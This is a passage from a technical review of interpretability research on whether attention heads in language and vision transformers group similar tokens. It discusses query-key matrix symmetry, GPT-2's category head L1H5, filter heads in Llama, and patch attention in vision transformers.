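| RoBERTa | 1.40 | 6.44 |
| ELECTRA | 2.14 | 5.98 |
| BERT before training | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training clearly creates a preference for words on the same topic, since the untrained model has none. The preference is modest in most of the models, at 32% to 40%, though an average over many heads could hide a few heads that group strongly. It shrinks when the selection includes less typical words, and again when words can belong to several topics. With the loosest of these selections, four of the five models are at 11% to 13%. None of the models is a pure decoder, since BART has a decoder but also an encoder that sees the whole input.

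On average, BERT attends more between words that often occur together, such as "bank" and "loan", than between similar words. Li and colleagues compared pairs of words from the same topic with an equal number of the pairs that occur together most often in Wikipedia. The same-topic pairs had more similar word vectors, with an average cosine of 0.47 against 0.32 in the smallest sets. But the pairs that occur together received 12% to 14% more attention, depending on the size of the sets.

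Li and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the effect of topics. That seems right for the word vectors, but the numbers for attention don't rule out that same-topic words attend to each other because they often appear together. The artificial documents can't settle this, because two words in them appear together unusually often only if they share a topic.

### Learning the centres of clusters

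A cluster of nearby points seems closer than a topic, which is a fixed list of words, to what people mean when they describe attention as grouping similar things. *Attention-based clustering* (Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion, 2025) studies a head whose tokens are points from two clusters. Each token is equally likely to come from either cluster, and equals its cluster's centre plus random noise with variance σ² in each of its d coordinates. The two centres, m₀ and m₁, are perpendicular and have length 1.

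Their model has two heads, each with a single trainable vector. Call these u₀ and u₁. In the first head, the score of token x attending to token y is (x · u₀)(u₀ · y), which is high if both tokens point along u₀. The head uses these scores directly as weights, without a softmax, and it passes each token on unchanged. For a sequence of L tokens, the combined output of the two heads for token x is

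output(x) = (2λ/L) Σₖ [(x · u₀)(u₀ · xₖ) + (x · u₁)(u₁ · xₖ)] xₖ,

where λ is a fixed scaling factor. Training minimises the average squared distance between each token and its output, and never tells the model which cluster a token belongs to.

If u₀ equals m₀, its inner product with a token is about 1 for tokens in the first cluster and about 0 for tokens in the second. The first head then sums the tokens in the first cluster and mostly leaves out the others. Each cluster has about L/2 tokens, so the factor 2/L turns the sum into an average, which estimates the first cluster's centre.

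Maulen-Soto and colleagues prove that training finds this solution from suitable starting points if λ is not too large and the steps are small enough. The vectors u₀ and u₁ then converge to the two centres, up to a change of sign that doesn't affect the output. However, nobody could choose these starting points without already knowing the centres, because each vector must begin perpendicular to the other head's centre. With noisy data, the two vectors must also begin perpendicular to each other.

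From other starting points, each head learned a mixture of both centres in the noise-free experiments. This happened because the output depends on the heads only through the sum u₀u₀ᵀ + u₁u₁ᵀ, which is the same for any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane containing m₀ and m₁. The loss is therefore the same whether each head matches one cluster or both heads mix the two. To separate the heads, Maulen-Soto and colleagues added a penalty for tokens that score highly with both u₀ and u₁. The heads then converged to the centres from random starting points. The remaining error was about 0.001 with little noise (σ = 0.3) and about 0.1 when the noise made the clusters overlap heavily (σ = 1).

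If the heads have learned the cluster centres and λ has the right value, the output for a token is, on average, exactly the centre of its cluster. For long sequences, the variance around the centre also falls, from dσ² for the original tokens to 2σ² for the outputs. With d = 64 coordinates and σ = 0.3, it falls from 5.76 to 0.18.

A short calculation shows what happens to an individual token. Write P for the sum m₀m₀ᵀ + m₁m₁ᵀ, which projects a vector onto the plane of the two centres. In a long sequence, the average of xₖxₖᵀ over all tokens approaches ½P + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and the output becomes

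output(x) = 2λ(½P + σ²I)Px = λ(1 + 2σ²)Px.

With λ = 1/(1 + 2σ²), this is Px, the token's own projection onto the plane. The head removes the noise in the other d − 2 directions and keeps all the noise within the plane, so a token halfway between the centres stays halfway between them. This explains why the heads achieve a lower loss than an ideal method that returns the exact centre for every token, a result Maulen-Soto and colleagues call striking. The loss is lower when the output is closer to the original token, noise included, and the projection keeps some of that noise.

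A head can do part of this without any training. Maulen-Soto and colleagues also considered sequences that each have their own pair of centres, and a head whose query, key and value maps are all the identity, so that its scores are plain inner products. By the same calculation, this head leaves the part of a token in the plane of its centres unchanged and multiplies the rest by 2σ²/(1 + 2σ²). At σ = 0.3, 15% of the rest remains, and at σ = 1, 67% does.

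These results show that attention can exploit clusters, but Maulen-Soto and colleagues built the comparison of like with like into their model. Each head uses the same vector for queries and keys, so its W is u₀u₀ᵀ or u₁u₁ᵀ, which meets both conditions for a true inner product. The model only has to learn which similarity is useful. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether training would produce this kind of comparison in a head with separate query and key maps.

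### Predicting in one direction or in both

Saponati and colleagues address that question with a calculation that applies to any data. To raise the score xᵢᵀWxⱼ most efficiently, training adds a multiple of the matrix xᵢxⱼᵀ to W. This matrix has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The total change to W from a text is

ΔW ∝ Σ βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ,

summed over all pairs in which the model uses token j to predict token i. The number βᵢⱼ is positive if more attention from i to j would have improved the prediction and negative if it would have made it worse.

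The update changes the score of any token x attending to any token y by βᵢⱼ(x · xᵢ)(xⱼ · y). If attention from "it" to "chicken" improved the predictions, tokens similar to "it" will now attend more to tokens similar to "chicken". The effect on another pair depends on how similar its tokens are to "it" and "chicken", respectively, but "it" and "chicken" need not be similar to each other. A head learns to match similar tokens only if attention between them improves the predictions.

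(The formula simplifies real training in two ways. It leaves out the softmax, and it treats W as if the model stored and updated it directly. In practice, the query and key maps change separately, and their current values distort each rank-one term.)

The training task now makes a difference. A model that predicts every token from all the others uses j to predict i and also i to predict j. The pair adds

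βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ + βⱼᵢ xⱼxᵢᵀ,

which is a symmetric matrix if the two β values are equal. Saponati and colleagues argue that they should be roughly equal, because two tokens that help to predict each other tend to do so to a similar degree. This is an assumption, and some pairs clearly violate it. In English text, "Francisco" almost guarantees that the previous word is "San", but "San" could just as well precede "Diego" or "Antonio".

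BERT-style training also fits the argument only in part. It picks 15% to 30% of the tokens for prediction, so the model predicts each of two tokens from the other in the same pass only when both are picked. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the updates are symmetric for this reason. Over many passes, training picks each of the two words about equally often, which could restore the balance. But the model usually sees a blank in place of a picked word, so "San" has a different vector when the model has to predict it than when it serves as context, whereas the proof treats the two vectors as the same.

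A decoder model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so the pair contributes a single term, xᵢxⱼᵀ, where i is the later token, without the transposed term xⱼxᵢᵀ to balance it. Saponati and colleagues prove that in this case W should develop more very large columns than very large rows. Column k of W multiplies coordinate k of the token that receives attention, so a few very large columns give a few properties of that token an outsized influence on the score. The proof assumes that most kinds of token serve as context more often than the model predicts them. A word that tends to come early in a text meets this condition, but one that is equally likely to appear anywhere does not.

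A head with a symmetric W does not necessarily measure similarity. If xᵢ and xⱼ are perpendicular and the β values are equal and positive, the pair adds a symmetric link like the one between animals and colours in the earlier example. Prediction in both directions therefore encourages mutual attention, but this meets only one of the two conditions for an inner product.

### The scores of trained models

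To measure the effect, Saponati and colleagues compare the symmetric part S of W with its skew-symmetric part T. Apart from a constant factor, their symmetry score is

s = (‖S‖² − ‖T‖²) / ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. (Their printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which does not fit the range of −1 to 1 that they state. The comparison between models is the same either way.) For a single term xᵢxⱼᵀ, the score is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Attention between unrelated tokens in one direction therefore pushes the score toward 0 rather than toward −1.

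The directionality score compares unusually large rows with unusually large columns. It adds up the lengths of the rows that exceed the average by a set margin, subtracts the same sum for columns, and divides the result by the total of the two sums. The score is negative when the column sum is larger. The table shows each model's median score across layers.

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
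|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | encoder | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | decoder | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | decoder | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The difference in symmetry is large. If the scores run from −1 to 1, the symmetric part accounts for about 75% of ‖W‖² in BERT-base, 58% in GPT-2 and 50% in Mistral 7B. A random matrix would also have 50%. Most of the other models follow the same pattern. BEiT, an image encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, has scores between 0.26 and 0.40.

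ModernBERT is the main exception among the encoders, with about the same symmetry as GPT-2. One possible reason is its rotary position encoding, which the LLaMA models and Mistral also use. A single W without the rotation captures only part of how such models compare tokens. The contrast between BERT and GPT-2 is easier to interpret because neither uses this encoding.

The directionality scores are less consistent. The smallest BERT model, an encoder, scores −0.79, lower than any decoder in the comparison. The published results list LLaMA 3 8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

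A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the training task is responsible. Saponati and colleagues trained models with the same 12-layer design on the same text, some to fill in missing words and others to predict the next word. The models that filled in missing words became more symmetric, especially in their later layers. The symmetry scores of the models that predicted the next word stayed close to zero overall, and their middle layers developed strong skew-symmetric parts.

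They also tested whether symmetry helps a model learn. In some encoders they gave the query and key maps identical starting values, which makes W symmetric and also a true inner product, so every head in these models began by measuring similarity. The "time saved" in the next table is the share of training that such a model could skip and still match the final loss of a model with ordinary starting values.

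| Encoder and training text | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama (web text) | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 4 layers, Jigsaw (online comments) | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |

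Similarity seems to be a good starting point for an encoder, though the benefit is much smaller in the deeper models, and on the Jigsaw comments the deeper model ended slightly worse. Training doesn't seem to push toward similarity, since the models that started out symmetric lost some of their symmetry as they learned, although they still ended up more symmetric than those with ordinary starting values. Saponati and colleagues mention a related result by Trockman and Kolter, who improved the accuracy of image classifiers by starting W close to the identity matrix, which amounts to starting with plain inner products.

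### Why decoders have less reason to compare symmetrically

Most widely used language models, including the GPT, Claude and Llama families, are decoders. Training pushes decoders only weakly toward symmetric comparison, and the argument from topics is no longer convincing for them. Li and colleagues' result depends on positions where the visible word may itself be the correct answer, whereas a decoder at the word "frog" has to predict the next word. In their artificial documents, each position draws its topic independently, so seeing "frog" gives no information about the next word beyond which topics the document contains. Extra attention to animals would only distort the prediction. In real text, neighbouring words tend to share a topic, so a decoder could benefit from grouping, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

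Another argument for asymmetry comes from language. Mehta's symmetric co-occurrence table gives the same scores for "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river", though only the first makes ordinary sense. The same is true of "the bank approved the loan" and "the loan approved the bank". The table records that "bank" and "approved" belong together, but not that the bank did the approving, so Mehta adds separate query and key maps.

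The example is weaker evidence than it seems. Earlier in the same paper, Mehta distinguishes the two river sentences by adding information about word order to a score that remains symmetric. A symmetric score can also produce unequal weights after the softmax. Symmetry does rule out a head in which "flooded" gives "river" a high score as its subject while "river" gives "flooded" a low one. A head that finds the subjects of verbs might well need this asymmetry, since nouns don't take subjects.

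A decoder also uses only one of these two scores. "Flooded" comes later in the sentence, so it can attend to "river", but not the reverse. Symmetry would matter only across different sentences, where it would force the score to stay the same when the two words appear in the opposite order with the same representations. Next-word prediction does not, in general, reward a model for that.

Even so, a decoder can contain heads that group similar tokens. Saponati and colleagues compute W for a whole layer by adding up the matrices of its heads, so a layer can score low on symmetry even if one of its heads is strongly symmetric. GPT-2 has a symmetry score of only 0.15, yet it contains the head that links animals with animals and colours with colours. Positive eigenvalues also dominated in more than half of the individual heads that O'Desky checked. Lee and colleagues' selector experiment showed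 that a head can also match a shared property through two different maps, in which case its W need not be symmetric.

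## Language-model heads that attend within a category

The clearest known case of grouping in a language model is L1H5, a head in GPT-2 small in which animal words attend to animal words and colour words to colour words. The name means layer 1, head 5, both counted from zero, so the head is in the second of the model's twelve layers. Later work found heads in much larger models that pick out the members of a category when the prompt asks for them. These heads also attend to words of one kind, but the token that attends to those words doesn't belong to the category.

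### L1H5 and its three rules

On shuffled lists, L1H5 follows the three rules from the earlier example: a word attends to other words from its category, does not attend to itself or its copies, and attends to the start marker if the list has no other word from that category. The rules hold for months, days of the week, names, verbs and logical operators as well as for colours and animals.

The researchers who analysed the head scored how well it follows these rules. For each word q in a list, they marked the words it should attend to and added up the attention weights on them to get P(q). The category score is the average of −log P(q) over all words, so a perfect head scores 0. For a word that puts 90% of its weight on the expected words, −log P(q) is 0.11, and for one that puts only half there, it is 0.69.

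L1H5 was an outlier, with a much lower score than any other head in the model. This doesn't show that grouping is rare, because a low score requires more than grouping. Suppose "horse" comes after "cat" and "dog", and a head divides the weight of "horse" equally among the three animals. Most people would call this grouping, but the expected words, "cat" and "dog", get only two thirds of the weight, so "horse" adds 0.41 to the score. The survey shows that no other head follows the three rules as closely as L1H5 does, but it doesn't show how many heads attend to a whole category, including the word itself.

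To find out what L1H5 responds to, the researchers replaced the output of each earlier part of the model with its average over all tokens and checked whether the category score got worse. Averaging out the positional information or the output of the first attention layer had almost no effect. The score did get worse when they averaged out either the vector that the model initially assigns to each word or the output of the first layer's MLP, a network that transforms each token's representation separately.

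Other words can influence a word's representation before it reaches L1H5 only through the first attention layer, so the head compares words almost regardless of their context. For example, it should treat "orange" the same in a list of fruit as in a list of paints. L1H5 therefore supports the concept claim only when the shared category is a fixed property of the words, like the topics in Li and colleagues' artificial documents.

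Because context hardly matters, the researchers could calculate the head's score for any two words without running the model on a text. They did this for 3,000 common English tokens and grouped them with the Leiden algorithm, which divides a network into communities that are more strongly linked within than between. The clusters looked coherent, but the researchers judged them by inspection, and the algorithm would divide any network into communities. The highest scores for "red" went to green, blue, yellow and white in various spellings, and no form of "red", including "RED", was among them. Similarly, "east" does not attend to "Eastern".

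This is odd if the head groups words by similarity, since no word is more similar to "red" than "red" itself. The researchers plotted the average score of word pairs against the cosine similarity of their vectors. The score peaked at a cosine of about 0.95 and was lower for identical words. Most pairs had a cosine between 0.6 and 0.9, so relatively few pairs determine the exact position of the peak.

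Below the peak, similarity and category are hard to tell apart. Colour words have similar vectors, so "red" would attend to "blue" whether the head detected colours or attended to any words with similar vectors except the most similar ones. Separating these explanations would require comparing pairs of words that are equally similar but differ in category, which the analysis did not do.

### Switching off the self-avoidance

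As the example with "cat" and "dog" showed, L1H5's pattern requires negative eigenvalues in the symmetric part of the head's query-key matrix. The researchers tested whether the negative eigenvalues they had found cause the self-avoidance. O'Desky's correction concerns the number of negative eigenvalues and does not affect this test. The researchers multiplied these eigenvalues by a factor α, set to 1.1, 0 and −0.5, and recalculated the scores. As α fell, words scored higher with themselves and kept their high scores with other words of the same category. Setting α to 0 removed these eigenvalues, and "red" then scored highly with "red" as well as with other colours. L1H5 thus resembles an ordinary similarity measure with a correction that lowers the scores of near-exact matches.

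They left out the skew-symmetric part of the matrix because the symmetric part reproduces the pattern on its own. The skew-symmetric part adds little to the scores between actual words, even though its largest singular value is 1.35, compared with 1.86 for the symmetric part.

The experiment changed a table of scores but did not test how the altered head would affect GPT-2's predictions. The analysis also did not cover what L1H5 passes on from the words it attends to. The head's purpose is therefore unclear. The representation of "red" already identifies the word, so attending to other colours may simply add to that information, but this is a guess.

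L1H5 may also have other roles in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour across a broad range of text rarely matches what a narrow test suggests. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

### Finding the fruit in a list

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines heads that select by category in Llama 3.3 70B, a decoder with 5,120 heads. A typical prompt contains a list (bus, peach, scooter, phone, pen), then an instruction to find the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". At the final colon, certain heads in the middle layers attend mainly to "peach". Sen Sharma and colleagues call them filter heads, after the programming function that selects list items that meet a condition.

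To test whether the colon's query encodes the request, they saved the query from a prompt where the task was to find a fruit. They then inserted it into a second prompt, which had different items and where the task was to find a vehicle. The head attended to the fruit in the second list, as expected if the query means "find a fruit".

Changing one head often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, because other heads counteracted the change. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore gave every head an on-off switch for the inserted query. They trained the switches on 1,024 examples to make the model choose the fruit in the second list, with a penalty for each head used. This left 79 heads, about 1.5% of the total. In 512 test examples, inserting these heads' queries made the fruit the most probable item in the list 86% of the time, compared with 0% for 79 random heads.

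They had found these heads using everyday objects, but the heads also worked for some other kinds of request. The table shows how often the inserted query determined the answer, both for these heads and for a set found the same way in Gemma 2 27B.

| What the request asks for | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| An object of a given category | 86% | 82% |
| A person with a given profession | 84% | 77% |
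| A landmark in a given country | 58% | 41% |
| A person of a given nationality | 50% | 30% |
| A word that rhymes with another | 4% | 2% |

The heads seem to depend on the relevant property already being in an item's representation. Llama's success on nationality rose from 50% to about 63% when the prompt began by telling it to recall each person's nationality. The heads hardly help with rhyme, which depends on sound.

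Llama also depends on the 79 heads to give the right answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues took prompts that the model answered correctly and prevented the last token from receiving anything through these heads except from the start marker. Accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. The researchers also located heads for counting the fruits in a list and for checking whether it contains any. Disabling those heads in the same way left accuracy at 90% for counting and 99% for checking, so the model must have other ways to do both.

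### Is a request for fruit grouping?

The colon's attention to "peach" looks like matching rather than grouping, because the colon carries a request for fruit but is not a fruit.

Two results indicate that the query at the colon carries a category, such as "fruit", rather than an answer the model has already worked out, such as "peach". If the query contained "peach", the heads would attend to "apple" in a second list because apples resemble peaches, and they would be comparing like with like. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by taking queries from prompts that asked for a category with no members in the list. These prompts had no answer to copy, yet the inserted query still determined the choice in 410 of 512 examples (80%). They also added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle". In a list with only one item from either category, the model chose that item 65% of the time.

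The model represents "fruit" in both the colon and the peach, so they can be said to share a latent concept if this only means that a common variable explains the attention. But the variable has a different role in each token, since the peach is a fruit and the colon encodes the prompt's request for one. A filter head also brings information about the peach to the end of the prompt, whereas a grouping head would exchange information among the fruits. All the inserted queries came from the end of a prompt, so the experiments do not test whether one fruit attends to another in these heads.

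In a further test, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the query for a fruit and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The selection therefore depends on what the key encodes about an item, not just on the item's place in the list.

This mechanism matters much less if the question comes before the list. In Llama, copying queries from one such prompt into another had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that the model can check each item as it reads and mark the representations of those that fit, so attention from the last token only has to locate the mark. To test this, they replaced the items' representations with those of the same words in neutral text, which lacked the mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last. When they added the mark to a wrong item and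 the question came first, the model tended to choose that item.

The model can therefore attend to the peach for two reasons, and a picture of the attention weights might not show which one applies. The model may compare the requested category with the category of each item. Or it may first work out which items answer this particular question, then look for items with that property.

### Isolating the category in queries and keys

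Inserting a whole query shows that it contains the request, but the query may contain much else. Lee and colleagues developed a method to isolate the part of queries and keys in which a head compares one chosen property. They call it contrastive covariance, and they first tried it on the artificial task in which a "selector" token has to find one of sixteen tokens by two codes. Each code is a short list of +1s and −1s, so the correct result is known in advance. To isolate the first code, the method goes through these steps:

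1. Take a selector's query q.
2. Pair it with a key k⁺ that has the same first code and a key k⁻ that has a different one. Give both keys the same second code, chosen at random.
3. Multiply every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key. For each pair, this gives a matrix, qkᵀ.
4. Average these matrices over many examples, separately for the k⁺ pairs and the k⁻ pairs, to get C⁺ and C⁻.
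5. Subtract to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. The second code contributes equally to both averages, so it cancels.
6. Apply singular value decomposition to ΔC. The number of components needed to account for 99% of its squared entries is the number of directions that the head uses for the first code. The singular vectors give these directions, one set for queries and one for keys.

In the simplest case, each code is a single +1 or −1. Let the query be (a, b) and the key (a′, b′), where a and a′ are the first codes and b and b′ the second. The product aa′ is 1 when the first codes match and −1 when they differ. In both cases, the products ab′, ba′ and bb′ average to 0 over many examples. The difference ΔC therefore has a 2 in its top left corner and 0 everywhere else. Its only component lies along the first coordinate of both vectors.

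The diagonal of ΔC also adds up to 2. The diagonal entries of qkᵀ always add up to the score q·k, so 2 is how much higher the average score is with a matching key than with a different one. Contrastive covariance thus divides this difference among directions.

In the artificial task, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough coordinates for both codes. The heads had 8 or 16 coordinates, and the codes had 2 to 12 entries. When the two codes together had more entries than the head had coordinates, the head packed them into shared directions and the method miscounted. A head in a real language model may have to compare far more properties than it has coordinates, so the method could miscount there too.

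The method also depends on a person to define what counts as a match. It can show where a head compares fruits with requests for fruit, but it won't reveal a property that nobody thought to test. If the fruits in the lists share another property, such as being edible, the calculation can't distinguish that property from being a fruit.

### Categories in Llama 3.1 8B

Lee and colleagues then used the method on the three heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that attended most selectively to requested items. They wrote 2,000 prompts, each with at least five items per category. They took the query from the last token, the matching keys from items in the requested category, and the contrasting keys from the other items.

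For each of the five categories, ΔC had a rank of one, which is why a single direction represents each category. This is less informative than it sounds, because the calculation almost guarantees it. Every query in the average for fruit comes from a request for fruit. If these queries are all close to their mean q̄, then

ΔC ≈ q̄(k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ,

where k̄⁺ is the mean key of the fruits and k̄⁻ the mean key of the other items. The product of one column vector and one row vector always has rank one. In the artificial task, the codes changed from query to query, which allowed higher ranks to appear.

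Within the five category directions, the axis with the most variation separated all the queries from all the keys, and the next two axes aligned them by category. The request and the fruit therefore differ along the first axis but agree in category, as one would expect if they are matched through a shared variable.

With thirteen categories, the keys of related categories also lay close together. Countries, states and cities formed one region, and animals and birds another. The keys thus reflect how closely categories are related as well as which category a token belongs to. A request for birds might therefore give other animals a higher score than vehicles, though the experiments do not measure this.

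When Lee and colleagues swapped the category parts of two keys, only part of the attention moved with them. Heads in Qwen 3 4B gave similar results.

Position may account for some of the rest. When an inserted query failed in Sen Sharma and colleagues' tests, the model sometimes chose the item in the same place as the answer to the original prompt. Averaging the query over several versions of a prompt, each with the answer in a different place, raised the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' method can also isolate order and word identity, which matter for linking a name to its attributes.

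### How common are such heads?

If 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several roles, a simple count of grouping heads may not be possible, because a head could group words in one text and do something unrelated in the next. An easier question to answer is whether a model has any heads that link tokens sharing a given concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in a text model, an image model and a model that handles both.

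They represent a concept, such as "joy" or "car", by a direction v in the model's representations. The inner product s of a token's representation with v measures how strongly the token shows the concept. A head is aligned with the concept if its query-key matrix contains the term vvᵀ with a positive factor γ, and if it also carries over information along v. Without the rest of the matrix, token i would attend to token j with the score

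γsᵢsⱼ.

In the clearest case of the concept claim, a head uses the same direction for queries and keys, and the score is high if both tokens strongly show the concept. Goldberg and colleagues found heads whose queries and keys both aligned positively with the concept direction for every concept in every model they studied. Disabling these heads shrank the gap between the tokens with the strongest concept signal and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

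Under this formula, such a head can fail to group a category properly. A token with s = 0 gives every token the same score. Two tokens with negative values of s get a positive score, so tokens that point away from the concept also attend to each other. Many tokens that belong to a concept have only a weak signal for it, so the head would link the clearest examples and miss many of the others. In one collection of labelled images, even in the best layer, only about 40% of the patches with a concept had a stronger signal than 98% of the patches from images without it.

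Positive alignment alone is also a weak requirement. In a head with random matrices, the factor for v in the query-key matrix and the factor for what the head carries over would each be positive half the time, so a quarter of random heads would pass both tests. The effect of disabling the heads is better evidence that they do something with the concept.

Some heads use a category to direct attention away from its members. Luger and colleagues measured this in a Claude Haiku 3.5 head in which a country's name attends to a foreign city. They wrote 185 sentences, each naming a country, four of its cities and one foreign city. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any domestic one. Before the head applies its query and key maps, the representations of a country and its own cities have an average cosine of +0.17. After Luger and colleagues subtracted the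 average query over countries and the average key over cities, the average cosine between a country's query and its own cities' keys was −0.47. It was close to zero for cities elsewhere, so sharing a country lowers the score.

The same head can also group tokens by a category that a survey of words alone would miss. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and had written information about Zambia into the representation of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median was 0.27. L1H5 was comparatively easy to find because its categories belong to the words themselves, whereas in later layers a token can carry a category unrelated to its own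 meaning.

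## Image patches: similar patches or useful context

Patches of the same object usually look alike, so vision transformers seem a likely place to find grouping. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* that the attention layers in these models group patches. On this view, a patch's representation is a label for what is visible there. The inner product of two labels measures how compatible they are, and each layer moves a patch's label toward those of compatible patches.

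In this argument, the score measures similarity between representations, which requires the query and key maps to agree. The case for grouping therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### Grouping in the outputs of attention layers

Mehrani and Tsotsos drew 1,800 images, each with four rows of small shapes. The rows alternated between two groups of shapes that differed in one property: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. The researchers tested five families of vision transformers and recorded what the attention layers added to each patch's representation, one coordinate at a time. If A₁ and A₂ are the average values of a coordinate over the two groups of shapes, their grouping index is

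GI = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂).

The index is 0 when both groups have the same value and 1 when only one group has a nonzero value. An index of 0.2 means one group's value is 1.5 times the other's, and 0.6 means it is four times as large. In a standard vision transformer, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for every property, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The other models also scored clearly above zero in almost all layers.

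However, the index doesn't show which patches attend to which. Suppose a coordinate of the value vectors is 0.9 for red shapes and 0.1 for blue ones. If every shape attends only to its own colour, the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, and the index is 0.8. The index is also 0.8 if every shape attends only to itself, or if red shapes attend only to blue ones and blue only to red, which swaps the two outputs. The experiment does show that the shapes don't all have the same attention weights, because their outputs would then be identical.

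Mehrani and Tsotsos also compared the model's outputs for the shapes and the background. In the standard model, the shapes' outputs were much stronger in early layers, but the gap shrank steeply with depth. They conclude that later layers increasingly group background patches with the shapes, which grouping by visual likeness should not do.

The "not attention" in their title refers to human attention, which an odd item in a scene tends to attract. In photographs of several similar objects and one odd one, nearly all the models had stronger attention outputs at the similar objects than at the odd one. This shows a difference between the models and people, but it is little evidence of whether the models group patches.

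*Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) describes an image model built entirely from grouping operations, with results competitive with those of other designs. But grouping is built into that model, whereas an ordinary vision transformer has to learn it.

### Where patches attend, layer by layer

Pan and colleagues measured attention weights directly in 16 models from six families. The original ViT and DeiT learn to classify images, and DeiT does so with help from a teacher model. CLIP learns to match images with captions. DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels. SimMIM, for example, learns to fill in the pixels of hidden patches.

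The researchers used the same 2,001 odd-one-out photographs as Mehrani and Tsotsos. In each photograph they chose one patch on the odd object and one on the ordinary objects. They then added up each patch's attention weights over three regions: the odd object, the ordinary objects and the background.

In most of the models, patches in early layers attended most to their own region. Attention to the background or to the other kind of object gradually grew in deeper layers. In SimMIM, attention to a patch's own region increased in later layers instead, but this increase disappeared after the researchers' version of the model was fine-tuned to classify images.

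Pan and colleagues call attention within a region "attention on same objects", but the ordinary objects form a single region. Attention from one ordinary object to another therefore counts as attention to the same object, so the measure can't test binding. It also doesn't fit the concept claim well, because the odd object belongs to the same category as the others and differs in a property such as colour or texture. Attention from a green apple to the red apples around it counts as attention to a different object, although all of them are apples.

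Another problem is that the background share depends on how much of the photograph the background covers. If the background covers 70% of the image, a patch that spreads its attention evenly gives 70% of it to the background. The growing share in deeper layers could therefore mean that patches attend selectively to useful context, or only that their attention is more evenly spread.

### How alike the paired directions are

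Pan and colleagues' second analysis avoids these problems because it uses the query-key matrix W and no images. The researchers took the singular value decomposition of W and averaged the cosines between its paired query and key directions, giving stronger components more weight:

average cosine = Σ σₖ cosₖ / Σ σₖ.

This average is (2 + 2 − 1)/5 = 0.6 for the earlier matrix diag(2, 2, −1), in which "cat" attends to "dog" more than to itself, and 0 for both matrices that link animals to colours.

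The average was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. Part of the early preference may not be specific to similar patches, because the representations of patches from unrelated images also had a positive average cosine similarity. When Pan and colleagues subtracted this baseline, the preference was smaller but still tended to fall with depth.

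The average rose again in the last few layers of SimMIM before fine-tuning, the DINO and DeiT models, and the largest ViTs. Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers depend most on the training task. Filling in hidden patches requires patches to be consistent with one another, while classification requires information from different parts of a scene.

SimMIM provides the best evidence for this explanation, because its late rise turned into a decline after fine-tuning for classification, while the model's design stayed the same. The other models fit the explanation less well. I-JEPA is self-supervised, but its main network has no late rise. DeiT and the largest ViTs have one even though they learn to classify. The training task clearly matters, but it can't explain all the differences.

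### Different patches that belong together

A component with a cosine of zero doesn't pair similar features, but it can still link different ones in a specific and understandable way.

To interpret the components, Pan and colleagues searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the images in which each one produced the highest scores. They then marked where patches pointed along the query direction and where they pointed along the key direction. In a DINO model, they found these links among the components with low cosines:

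- An animal's face attends to its eyes, nose and mouth.
- The lower part of a car attends to the upper part and the wheels.
- A fish in someone's hand attends to the person.
- The background attends to food.

The car component links parts that look different but belong to the same kind of object, which is nearly the opposite of attention by visual likeness. This is evidence against the similarity claim but compatible with the concept claim. It doesn't establish binding, because a rule that links car bottoms to car tops could also link the bottom of one car to the top of another.

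The fish and the person are separate objects. Pan and colleagues suggest that the person provides context, such as that someone is holding the fish. A low cosine can therefore reflect attention between parts of one object or between different objects, and the average doesn't distinguish these two cases.

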